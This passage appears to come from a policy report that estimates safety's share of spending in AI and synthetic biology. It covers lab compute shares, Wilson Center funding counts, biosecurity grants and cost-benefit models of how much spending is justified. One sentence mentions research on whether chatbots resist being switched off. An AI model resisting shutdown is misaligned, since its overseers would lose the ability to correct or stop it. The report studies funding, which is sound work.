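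The evidence for the other large developers is thinner. Google DeepMind appears in both counts, xAI only in the staff count and Meta in neither. Their costs would be hard to separate even with good accounts, because Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, all run large businesses outside AI research.

### Safety as part of ordinary development

When outsiders say the numbers are low, companies can reply that safety is part of everybody's job, as Anthropic did to Glass.ai. This argument has some merit. An engineer who removes instructions for making nerve agents from a model's training data is doing safety work, whatever their job title. If a company holds back a finished model for a month of extra tests, the lost sales are also a cost of safety, but they won't appear in payroll or compute records.

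Anthropic also argues that good safety research needs close contact with the most capable models, and its *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026) repeats this view. Anthropic would build those models anyway, because it sells them. If part of their cost counted as safety spending on these grounds, nearly every expansion of the business would look like a contribution to safety.

Overlap between safety and commercial work can also make the safety figures too high. Safety staff help make products more reliable, and companies learn how capable their new models are from tests for dangerous abilities. An estimate that adds the safety part of ordinary engineering should also subtract the commercial part of safety teams' work.

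Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how much of its compute went to research that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic counted that research as capability, so safety could be part of the work of all its key teams, as the company claims, and still have a 6 percent share of compute. A large amount of mixed research would support the company's reply to Glass.ai, and an amount near zero would suggest that safety is mostly the work of a few teams.

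A compute share also has to be combined with a figure for people. In 2025 compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or 58 percent. If research spending consists only of compute and staff, safety's share of it is:

Safety share = k × c + (1 − k) × p

Here k is the share of research spending that goes to compute, c is safety's share of research compute, and p is safety's share of the cost of research staff. If k is 70 percent and c is 6 percent, safety gets 5.2 percent of research spending when p is 3.4 percent, which is the share of all staff at the four companies that Glass.ai found working on safety, and 10.2 percent when p is 20 percent. Knowing p would narrow the estimate considerably. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is close to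 k, mainly to follow how far AI systems are replacing researchers.

Other developers would need to use the same definitions, and a company would have an incentive to relabel its projects if the figures affected its reputation. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability work for limiting the compute that companies spend on it, perhaps by law. Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss a capability project, and they ignore activities that use little compute. Both choices make sense for slowing AI development, but they would probably make an estimate of safety spending too low, because so much safety research uses little compute.

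Auditors could check the classification if companies kept suitable records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every computing job, including the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, separate capability work from everything else and publish the totals. They do not think this basic version would be reliable if a company were determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

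That may be accurate enough to tell whether a company has cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, as in their example, but it may not be accurate enough to measure safety's share. An error of 6 percent of all compute would exceed the 4 percent that safety receives in the illustration for Anthropic. Their main division, between capability research and everything else, also wouldn't isolate safety, because everything else includes serving customers. A company could shift chips from research to serving customers and report a large fall in its capability share without running any more safety experiments. A useful disclosure for this purpose would separately report the compute used for safety, mixed work and serving customers.

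Outside inspectors can do some of the checking, but companies may still limit what the inspectors publish. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, and to let them monitor measures such as the compute split. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave an idea of how this might work in the autumn of 2026, when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

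Companies can fairly withhold details of a training method to protect technical secrets, but that reason is much weaker for a quarterly split of compute and staff costs. Anthropic has already published safety's share for one week, and a competitor would learn little more from the size of the mixed category.

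## Safety's share of synthetic-biology funding

In synthetic biology, the strongest support for the 1 percent claim is a count of US government research funding from 2008 to 2014. Of roughly $820 million, $1.8 million, or 0.2 percent, went to projects that clearly studied risk. The count is more than ten years old and leaves out private investment, which has grown a great deal since then. Biosecurity funding has grown too. Money from two philanthropic funders in 2026 equals about 1.4 percent of venture investment in the field by a broad count, or 24 percent by a narrow one. Neither percentage reliably measures safety's share, but both are high enough that the old result may no longer hold.

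### Four projects in seven years

The count comes from the Wilson Center's *U.S. Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding* (2015). Researchers at the center, a policy institute in Washington, searched a federal database for projects with "synthetic biology" in the title or summary. They also went through agency budgets and asked officials and grant holders for missing amounts.

DARPA was the largest funder by the end of the period, with spending that rose from almost nothing in 2010 to nearly $110 million in 2014. Over the whole period, the National Science Foundation gave about $138 million and the National Institutes of Health more than $120 million. The Department of Energy had a programme of about $30 million a year, and the Department of Agriculture gave a little over $5 million.

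The estimate for the rest of the Defense Department is the least reliable part of the total. The department's project budgets are not public, so the Wilson Center assumed that half of each relevant programme's budget went to synthetic biology. This estimate accounts for $200 million of the $819 million total. Excluding it lowers the total to $619 million and raises the share for risk research from 0.22 to 0.29 percent.

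The $1.8 million paid for four projects, all funded by the National Science Foundation. The 2015 report describes risk research only loosely, as work on possible effects on human health and the environment. For an earlier version of the count, the Wilson Center's *Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding in the United States and Europe* (2010), researchers looked specifically for studies of accidental laboratory releases, deliberate use in the open (such as growing engineered algae in ponds to make fuel), and very unlikely events with enormous consequences. They found none in about $430 million of US spending since 2005.

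Neither description mentions theft or deliberate misuse, so the counts may have missed research on biosecurity. The 2010 count also classed a $399,000 project called "Cultural Cognition of Synthetic Biology Risks" as research on ethical, legal and social issues rather than on risk.

The Wilson Center acknowledged that the $1.8 million figure was incomplete, because the Department of Energy and DARPA had also paid for risk research in amounts the researchers could not determine. Two papers published in 2015, for example, described ways to contain engineered microbes. One described making the microbes depend on artificial amino acids not found outside the laboratory. The other listed a $3 million Energy Department grant to the Harvard biologist George Church among its funding sources. Counting that whole grant as risk research would raise the share to 0.59 percent, or 0.78 percent if the uncertain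 defence money is left out of the total. To reach 1 percent of the larger total, the count would have to have missed about $6.4 million of risk research. Two big agencies could have spent that much over seven years, so "under 1 percent" was probably, but not certainly, true of federal funding at the time.

Research on ethical, legal and social issues received about another $8 million, or roughly 1 percent of the total. The drop from 4 percent in the 2010 count does not show that this research collapsed, because $15 million of the earlier figure came from a single Energy Department programme, and the later figure is too small to include it.

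The department's part of the total had changed as well. In 2009 a source there told the Wilson Center by email that two entire programmes, worth more than $230 million a year, could reasonably be counted as synthetic biology. The center counted half. Five years later, the department pointed by email to the single programme of $30 million. The percentage is a poor guide to change over time because it depends so much on how an official interprets the term "synthetic biology".

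Nanotechnology is a more useful comparison. The US government's nanotechnology programme spent around 3.5 percent of its money on risk research between 2005 and 2012. At that rate, synthetic biology would have had $29 million for risk research. That is sixteen times what the Wilson Center found, so even a large undercount would not account for the difference.

### Private investment since the count

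Federal grants exceeded $200 million in 2014 and were a large part of the field's funding that year. Synthetic biology companies raised about $500 million in the first part of 2015, more than in 2013 and 2014 combined, according to industry figures that the Wilson Center cited. Venture investment reached $12.2 billion in 2024, up from $10.7 billion in 2023, according to SynBioBeta's *2025 Investment Report* (2025). An updated count of federal grants would therefore miss much of the field's funding, even if the count were perfect.

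SynBioBeta, an industry group that runs conferences for synthetic-biology companies, defines the field broadly. The roughly 900 companies in its *Investment Trends in Synthetic Biology* (2025) include drug developers, food companies, and makers of laboratory robots and software. An earlier edition, *Synthetic Biology Annual Investment Report 2018* (2018), disclosed that all the companies behind the analysis did business with startups, investors or both. Such companies have little to gain from understating the field's size, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

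New Market Pitch, a market-research company, counts only firms that specialise in synthetic biology. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the synthetic biology market?* (2026) puts their funding at about $646 million in 2024, one-nineteenth of SynBioBeta's total for that year, and $696 million in 2025. In *Biotechnology*, a policy brief on European security, Klumpp, Alexander and Hensing (2025) put venture investment in synthetic biology at under $7 billion in 2023, well below SynBioBeta's $10.7 billion for the same year. They also warn that data on biotechnology funding are often not detailed enough.

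The trend in 2026 also depends on the definition. New Market Pitch counted $238 million from January to May, a slower pace than in 2025, and the three largest deals made up more than half of it. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) reports that total biotechnology venture investment rose 22 percent in the first half of the year, although the earliest funding rounds shrank by 15 percent, to $4.4 billion. A constant amount of safety spending would therefore have become a larger share of New Market Pitch's total but a smaller share of all biotechnology venture investment.

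### Money for biosecurity

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year, in addition to its AI grants. The OpenAI Foundation has also begun funding the field, with $17.2 million to SecureBio, an organisation that looks for dangerous pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Most detection systems check samples against a list of known threats, so they could miss a pathogen engineered to match nothing on the list. Sequencing everything in the sample avoids that problem, but it is slow. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the grant should help cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three within a year. It will also let the laboratory process more samples, as the price of supplies has kept it running well below capacity.

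The OpenAI Foundation has probably committed more to biology than this one grant, but Zaremba did not say how much of the $130 million he announced was for biology. Manifund reports that the foundation appointed Dan Wattendorf in July to lead its work on "bio-resilience". Even a complete figure would cover more than synthetic-biology safety, because the foundation wants to prepare society for natural outbreaks as well as those that AI makes possible.

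Investors have also started to fund biosecurity companies. OpenAI backed Valthos, a biosecurity software maker that raised $30 million, and then led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, according to Code Mastery Centre's *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025). This $45 million is safety spending in the sense that it pays for defences, but it is also private investment in biotechnology, so it could be counted on both sides of the comparison.

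Some philanthropic money could now also be counted twice. Coefficient Giving has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and Manifund reports that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. By default, Coefficient will give its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect. The cash it invests will still appear in the companies' funding rounds, so adding a funder's spending to the amounts that biosecurity companies raise would count that cash twice.

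Companies that make synthetic DNA also pay for some safety work. Most belong to an industry consortium whose members check customers and orders at their own expense. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020) notes that no law required these checks at the time, but does not estimate their cost.

### A range rather than a ratio

Coefficient's $150 million and the SecureBio grant total $167 million. The table shows that amount as a share of four funding totals, which range from funding for companies that specialise in synthetic biology to all financing for drug developers. The third total comes from Silicon Valley Bank, as reported in Fortune's *Investors plunking billions of dollars into AI focused biopharma companies* (2025), and the fourth comes from the trade publication BioWorld.

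| Total | Amount | 1 percent of it | $167M as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised synthetic biology companies, 2025 (New Market Pitch) | $696M | $7M | 24 percent |
| Synthetic biology, broadly defined, 2024 (SynBioBeta) | $12.2B | $122M | 1.4 percent |
| US biopharma investment, 2024 (Fortune) | $21.2B | $212M | 0.8 percent |
| All biopharma financing, 2024 (BioWorld) | $102.15B | $1.02B | 0.16 percent |

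SynBioBeta's total is probably the fairest of the four for a claim about "investment in synthetic biology", since many of the field's products are medicines. The 1.4 percent is still only a rough comparison, because the grants are from 2026 and cover only two funders, while the investment is from 2024. Much of the $167 million pays for defences that would work equally well against a natural pandemic.

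A proposal that investors reserve 1 percent for biosecurity could mean $7 million or $122 million a year, depending on which total in the table is used, even if everyone agreed that the proposal applied only to synthetic biology.

A narrow count of safety spending would include only the screening of DNA orders and research on the risks of engineered organisms. It would be the closest successor to the Wilson Center's figure, but this report lacks figures for what DNA companies spend on screening and what governments now spend on the research. If the two amounts totaled $20 million a year, for example, they would equal 0.16 percent of SynBioBeta's total and 2.9 percent of New Market Pitch's. Adding government research grants to the totals would lower both percentages. The popular claim could be true under this definition, depending on which total is used.

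A broad count would add laboratory biosafety and all pandemic defences, including those of governments, and could easily produce an absurd result. If governments spent $12 billion a year on disease surveillance, emergency vaccines and military biodefence, the "safety share" would be about 100 percent of SynBioBeta's total. As with vaccines, only spending aimed specifically at engineered or escaped organisms should count. That amount is the most important missing figure, and governments would find it hard to supply because the same hospital beds and virus tests are used in any epidemic.

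### Why biology is harder to measure

In biology, the largest boundary problem comes from public health and defence budgets that nobody set up with synthetic biology in mind. Governments would track influenza and vaccinate soldiers even if synthetic biology did not exist. AI safety has no close equivalent to this spending, since hardly anyone would pay to study whether chatbots resist being switched off if chatbots did not exist. AI has its own boundary problems, such as training that makes a model both safer and more useful, but they mostly arise inside AI companies.

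Much protective work is also ordinary biotechnology. The Wilson Center's total includes money from the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program and a DARPA programme on diagnostics. Both exist to protect people, but the center counted them as synthetic biology and not as research on its risks, which made the share spent on risk research look smaller. In 2010, officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that all of its programmes for detecting biological threats used synthetic genetic material, so buying those detectors was spending on both synthetic biology and biosecurity. AI tools for biologists will probably make the two kinds of spending even harder to separate. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the intelligence age* points out that the same abilities can help scientists develop treatments and affect biological security.

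Containment is a running cost of laboratories, so a search of project summaries will not find it. If it took 1 percent of the $819 million in the federal count, it would have cost $8.2 million, more than four times the spending on risk research. Trump and colleagues describe a similar problem in biosecurity, which institutions treat as an obligation to cover from their own funds and tend to spend as little on as possible. Each institution may spend little, but many institutions pay. By 2015 the Wilson Center had identified more than 565 organisations doing synthetic biology.

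Some safety work barely involves a budget. In iGEM, an international student competition that drew 280 teams in 2015, judges and team leaders must review the safety of each team's materials and planned experiments. A safety committee also reviews the projects, and a commercial partner screens them for hazards. The FBI has sponsored the competition, partly to learn about possible threats. Counting all this work as safety investment would mean including volunteers' time, a company's donated services and FBI spending.

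AI spending is much more concentrated than synthetic biology spending. Outsiders learned something about a large part of the AI field when Anthropic published safety's share of its research compute for one week, but no single synthetic biology company could provide as much information about its field. Even a survey of every laboratory would first need definitions of "synthetic biology" and "biosecurity", since neither term has one that everyone accepts. The Wilson Center warned that its figure for the National Institutes of Health might be too low because the agency seemed to use "synthetic biology" differently from other agencies.

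### One percentage for two fields

People who quote "under 1 percent" as safety's share of both AI and synthetic biology are usually combining measurements of different things. The low figures for AI come mostly from dividing donations by the cost of data centres. The Wilson Center's figure for synthetic biology, 0.22 percent, is a true share because it divides federal research on risk by all federal research in the field. Its closest counterpart in AI is Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute, which is about 27 times as high. These two figures are not fully comparable either, since Anthropic's covers one week at a company known for safety and the Wilson Center's covers seven years of government grants. But any comparison of safety's share of research in the two fields has to start from figures like these, and they do not support a single percentage for both.

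Dividing donors' safety funding by venture investment gives a fairer comparison of the two fields. For AI, the $1.85 billion that the main funders may give in 2026 is 0.7 percent of the $258.7 billion in venture investment that AI firms received in 2025. For synthetic biology, the ratio is 1.4 percent, as the table shows. That is about twice the ratio for AI, although the two would be roughly equal if half of the biosecurity money were really for natural disease.

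Pooling the two fields would hide any such difference because AI is so much larger. Adding the $167 million in biosecurity grants to AI's $1.85 billion, and SynBioBeta's $12.2 billion to the $730 billion of planned capital expenditure, gives a combined ratio of 0.27 percent. Without those grants, the ratio would be 0.25 percent.

The pooled figure would also count some money twice. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is biosecurity spending, but it may also be part of the $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to give for AI safety. On the investment side, Fortune reports that drug companies focused on AI raised $5.6 billion in 2024, and a firm that uses AI to design proteins could appear in the totals for both fields.

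## How much safety spending would be justified

A low safety share shows underspending only if extra money would prevent enough harm to be worth its cost. By the standard US agencies apply to other dangers, another $1 billion for AI safety is worthwhile if it saves at least 100 American lives on average. Cutting the chance of human extinction by about one in 3.4 million would meet that standard. The required reduction is so small that current spending is probably too low. Estimates of the right total are much less reliable. According to the best-known estimate, spending at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year is justified in most scenarios, but its model relies on an assumption about how effective the spending would be and appears to undercount the cost.

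### What the next billion has to buy

Economists compare the next dollar of safety spending with the harm it would prevent. The best precautions usually come first, so each further dollar tends to prevent less harm, and spending should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

This comparison requires putting a dollar value on deaths avoided. The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together avoid one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this measure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

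At $100,000 per person, the United States, with about 340 million people, should pay at most $34 trillion to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction completely, which no known programme could do. A programme that removes only a little of the risk has to save an average of 100 lives for each $1 billion spent, at the same value of $10 million per life. Since extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, the programme has to lower the probability of extinction by one in 3.4 million for each $1 billion, which is about 0.003 percent of a 1 percent risk. Doubling the $1.85 billion that outside funders may give in 2026 would have to save 185 lives on average.

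The field probably has some unfunded work that good. But research that achieves nothing isn't worth funding at any price, and research that makes dangerous systems arrive sooner could do more harm than good.

### Jones's model

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying away from work and shops, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He reasons that a similar sacrifice might make sense if AI is at least as dangerous. He acknowledges that the analogy is loose and that nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount for Covid.

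In his model, one person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. The person cares only about their own life, so future generations count for nothing. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar's worth of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra chance of survival helps. Jones rearranges this condition into:

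s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side of the equation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

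Effectiveness depends on how much people already spend, so the full model needs a curve. Jones assumes that money can never remove part of the risk, and that the removable part shrinks exponentially:

Remaining risk = unremovable part + removable part × e^(−as)

a = −T × ln(1 − f)

T is the number of years in the period, and f is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range.

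| Assumption | Main case | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Fraction of that part eliminated by one year's GDP (f) | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger strikes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

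The main case works out as follows. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger strikes, which lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting the future at 1 percent a year lowers it further, to about 122. Money can remove a risk of 0.5 percent, so removing all of that would be worth 0.61 years of GDP (the model treats GDP and consumption as equal). Call this amount W. The best share then solves:

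e^(as) = a × W × (1 − s)²

The squared term reflects Jones's assumption about risk aversion, which is that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. When a is 6.93, both sides of the equation are about 3 at an s of 15.8 percent. Spending that much every year for a decade removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Changing one assumption at a time gives estimates of justified spending from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP. The lowest assumes that money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the highest gives some weight to a future generation as large as the present population. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $10 million gives 8.3 percent.

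Justified spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in about 65 percent of them, and no spending is justified in 33 percent, generally because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. When Jones lets the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post summarising the paper, puts 1 to 8 percent of US GDP at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The lower figure is right for a GDP of $29 trillion, but 8 percent of that would be $2.3 trillion.

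### Half the effectiveness, and ten years of cost

Suppose spending a year's GDP would eliminate only a quarter of the removable risk, instead of half. In the main case, the parameter a falls to 2.88 and the best share falls from 15.8 to about 11 percent. That spending also removes less risk, leaving 0.86 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the same change reduces the best share from 8.3 percent to zero, because even the first dollar is no longer worth spending.

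The best share to spend on safety can rise when the spending is less effective. At a risk of 2 percent, halving its effectiveness raises the share slightly, from 23 to 24 percent. When the stakes are high enough, people facing a danger that is hard to reduce keep spending past the point where they would have stopped if the spending worked better.

But all these shares look too high given the model's assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at only about 0.6 years of GDP, and the spending would remove only two-thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to come from the length of the period. In the March 2025 working paper, Jones calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares that benefit with only one year of lost consumption.

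The price per life shows the same problem. Spending initially reduces each person's risk by 0.35 percentage points per year's worth of GDP, or $85,000 per person. Dividing $85,000 by 0.35 percent gives about $24 million per life saved, well above the assumed value of $10 million. With those numbers, a consistent calculation would put optimal spending at zero.

A standard result from computer security also suggests a much lower figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Jones's curve fits those assumptions. For a removable loss of 0.6 years of GDP, the limit is 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

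Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect in the equations as dividing the risk by ten, so each share below corresponds to a risk ten times as large as the one in the paper. The last column and the corrected risks are new calculations from Jones's equations.

| Risk in Jones's paper | Risk after counting ten years of cost | Best share of GDP, f = 50 percent | Best share of GDP, f = 25 percent |
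|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0 |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 15.8 percent | 11 percent |
| 2 percent | 20 percent | 23 percent | 24 percent |

With the other main assumptions unchanged, the corrected model justifies spending only when the risk exceeds 2.4 percent, or 5.7 percent if money is half as effective. The correction would also lower the averages from the simulations. The abstract of the book version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still gives the justified amount as 1 percent of GDP or more in most scenarios.

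This does not mean that AI safety already gets too much money. The model compares sacrifices of whole percentages of GDP, and its curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth billion. Real research fields usually have a few very good opportunities and many mediocre ones. If the best $10 billion of safety work could remove one-hundredth of a 1 percent risk, it would save 34,000 American lives on average, at about $300,000 each. Jones's main assumptions rule out such work, but they are not based on evidence about safety research.

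### The price of certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much consumption people would give up each year, forever, to make the arrival of very powerful AI completely safe. If the alternative were a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, they estimate that people would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption.

The "p(doom)" in the paper's title is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. The paper derives it from four other probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals then conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that initially good goals later go wrong without correction (p₄).

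p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each of the four is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

For a risk of immediate extinction, the simplest version of their payment calculation reduces to:

Share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/r))

Here p is the chance of extinction once AI has taken over, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is economic growth under AI, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, g/r is 10. The results imply that ln C is about 10.8. If p is 10 percent, the exponent is −2.08 and the payment is 87.5 percent.

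The payment is less painful than it sounds because the economy would be growing by 30 percent a year, returning people to today's level of consumption after about seven years. With growth of 5 percent, the payment falls to 71 percent. The value of C also looks far too high, since it implies that people now consume nearly 50,000 times the survival minimum. A multiple of 50 would lower the original payment to 75 percent.

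The bigger difference from Jones is that Growiec and Prettner's calculation doesn't include what safety research can achieve. They calculate the value of certainty, so 87.5 percent is the most people should pay for a guarantee, which nobody can provide. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal, which may be true but doesn't follow from the size of the payment alone.

They also argue that even the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses fears of extinction, would justify paying at least 10 percent of consumption. That calculation assumes an AI takeover and a 1 percent chance of each of the two kinds of failure. But their own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at only one in 200, which makes the total risk about 0.01 percent. With that risk, the formula gives roughly 0.2 percent of consumption. For the United States, that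 would still be about $40 billion a year, but again only for removing the risk completely.

Risk aversion matters even more than growth. At the level of risk aversion Growiec and Prettner prefer, society should accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 percent growth. At the lower level used in the payment formula, it should accept up to 45 percent.

### A third of research budgets

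*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known target for safety's share. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The target comes from scientists rather than a cost-benefit model. The paper's 25 authors include several of the most prominent AI researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

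The one-third figure proposed by Bengio, Hinton and others is a judgment. They introduce it with the words "Given the stakes" and offer no calculation, adding only that it would be comparable to spending on capabilities. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety* notes that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Without a calculation, there are no stated assumptions to explain the change.

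They do argue for spending more. Bigger models will not automatically solve many of the technical problems, and few people have worked on these problems, so extra research may make progress. They also admit they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Their argument supports spending more, but it does not show whether the right share is 15, 33 or 50 percent.

The definition of safety is broad too. It covers reducing bias, making systems reliable in new situations, and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations. A company could get much closer to a third by counting work it already does for its products.

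The target of one third is still small next to Jones's figures. Spending a third of Anthropic's estimated computing costs for research and internal use on safety would come to about $4 billion a year, compared with about $700 million at 6 percent. Five companies of that size would spend $20 billion a year on safety computing, or 0.07 percent of US GDP. One percent of GDP is $290 billion, more than fourteen times as much.

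A fixed share has some practical appeal because safety spending would grow automatically whenever a company expanded its research, and companies would not have to agree on the probability of extinction first. But the rule ties safety spending to budgets rather than danger. If capability research became cheaper and faster, companies might have to address a larger risk with a third of a smaller budget.

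### Disputed risks and unmeasured returns

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected range from below 0.01 percent (LeCun) to more than 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk), and a group of successful forecasters put it at 0.38 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In the corrected version of his model, a 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 0.38 percent risk would justify spending nothing. The survey's answers cover more than the next ten years, so using them directly in the model probably overstates the case for spending.

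Disagreement about the risk doesn't justify treating it as zero. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the view that the danger is 10 percent, and otherwise expects no danger, should put the overall risk at 1 percent. The next $1 billion of safety spending also has to meet a less demanding test than the model's. At a risk of 0.38 percent, it would be justified if it removed about one part in 13,000 of the danger.

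*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different doubt, pointing out that work like Jones's assumes superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. That is fair, but a reader who thinks such systems might leave people alone can enter a lower risk in Jones's model.

Assumptions about the returns to safety research are harder to defend. In Jones's model, spending a year's GDP on safety eliminates anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk, a range that reflects near-total uncertainty. Gan's model gives more specific results. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. But Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, so they show only what would happen if safety research worked as assumed.

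Funders can respond to this uncertainty by increasing spending in stages and checking whether the work finds faults in real systems. Money can partly reduce uncertainty about a research field, but not quickly if the field lacks qualified people. Spending several percent of GDP on a field of a few thousand researchers would probably waste most of the money.

Safety research that also makes models more capable can undo some of its benefit. If a project prevents ten units of harm but speeds up developments that cause four, only six should count. Gan finds that committing early to a fixed safety share has little downside, except when safety work also advances capability. Protecting model files, running outside tests and preparing for emergencies probably advance capability less than improving how models follow instructions does, so the mix of projects matters as well as total spending.

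Delay also has drawbacks. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 300,000 more deaths, the same number expected from a 0.09 percent risk of killing everyone in the country. Slower progress can also prolong exposure to systems that are already dangerous. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes research in which faster development reduces total risk because safety arrives sooner.

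These objections apply to slowing AI, but more safety spending need not slow it. In Gan's model, safety research can use computing power that would otherwise serve customers, without delaying new capabilities. Donations or taxes, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones raises as a question, could also pay for it. Some delay is likely if safety projects take scarce researchers from capability teams. But the delay would also give safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, so it could raise or lower risk overall.

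Safety spending has to reduce risk more to be justified for donors than for governments. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. At that cost, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. Spending the same money on safety would match that if it lowered the probability of an extinction that would kill about 8.2 billion people by 1 in 41,000. That is about 80 times the reduction needed to justify the spending for a government that counts only its own citizens. Donors who also value future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

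### Engineered pandemics

The same method works for biosecurity, and Jones says his framework could apply to other existential risks. He also cites earlier authors who used the value of a life to argue for large spending against various catastrophes. The most useful figure in his paper is for a natural pandemic. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming that it killed 0.44 percent of people.

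That is the value of avoiding a pandemic that would otherwise be certain to happen. An estimate for an engineered pandemic must also account for how likely it is and how much a precaution would reduce that likelihood. If the chance of an equally deadly engineered pandemic were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, removing the threat would be worth about 0.28 percent of GDP, or $80 billion a year. Records of natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents help with such estimates, but there are few deliberate attacks to learn from.

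A small increase in spending is again easier to evaluate. Setting aside 1 percent of synthetic-biology investment for safety would raise $122 million a year, based on SynBioBeta's total. To justify that cost, the money would have to save about 12 American lives a year on average. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, so lowering the yearly probability of a pandemic on that scale by one in 107,000 would be enough.

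Researchers can directly test how well some biosecurity measures work. For example, they can place disguised orders for dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers notice, or measure how much of a harmless test aerosol an air filter removes. Estimating how many lives these measures would save still requires guessing how often somebody would try to cause a pandemic.

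## Why companies underinvest in safety

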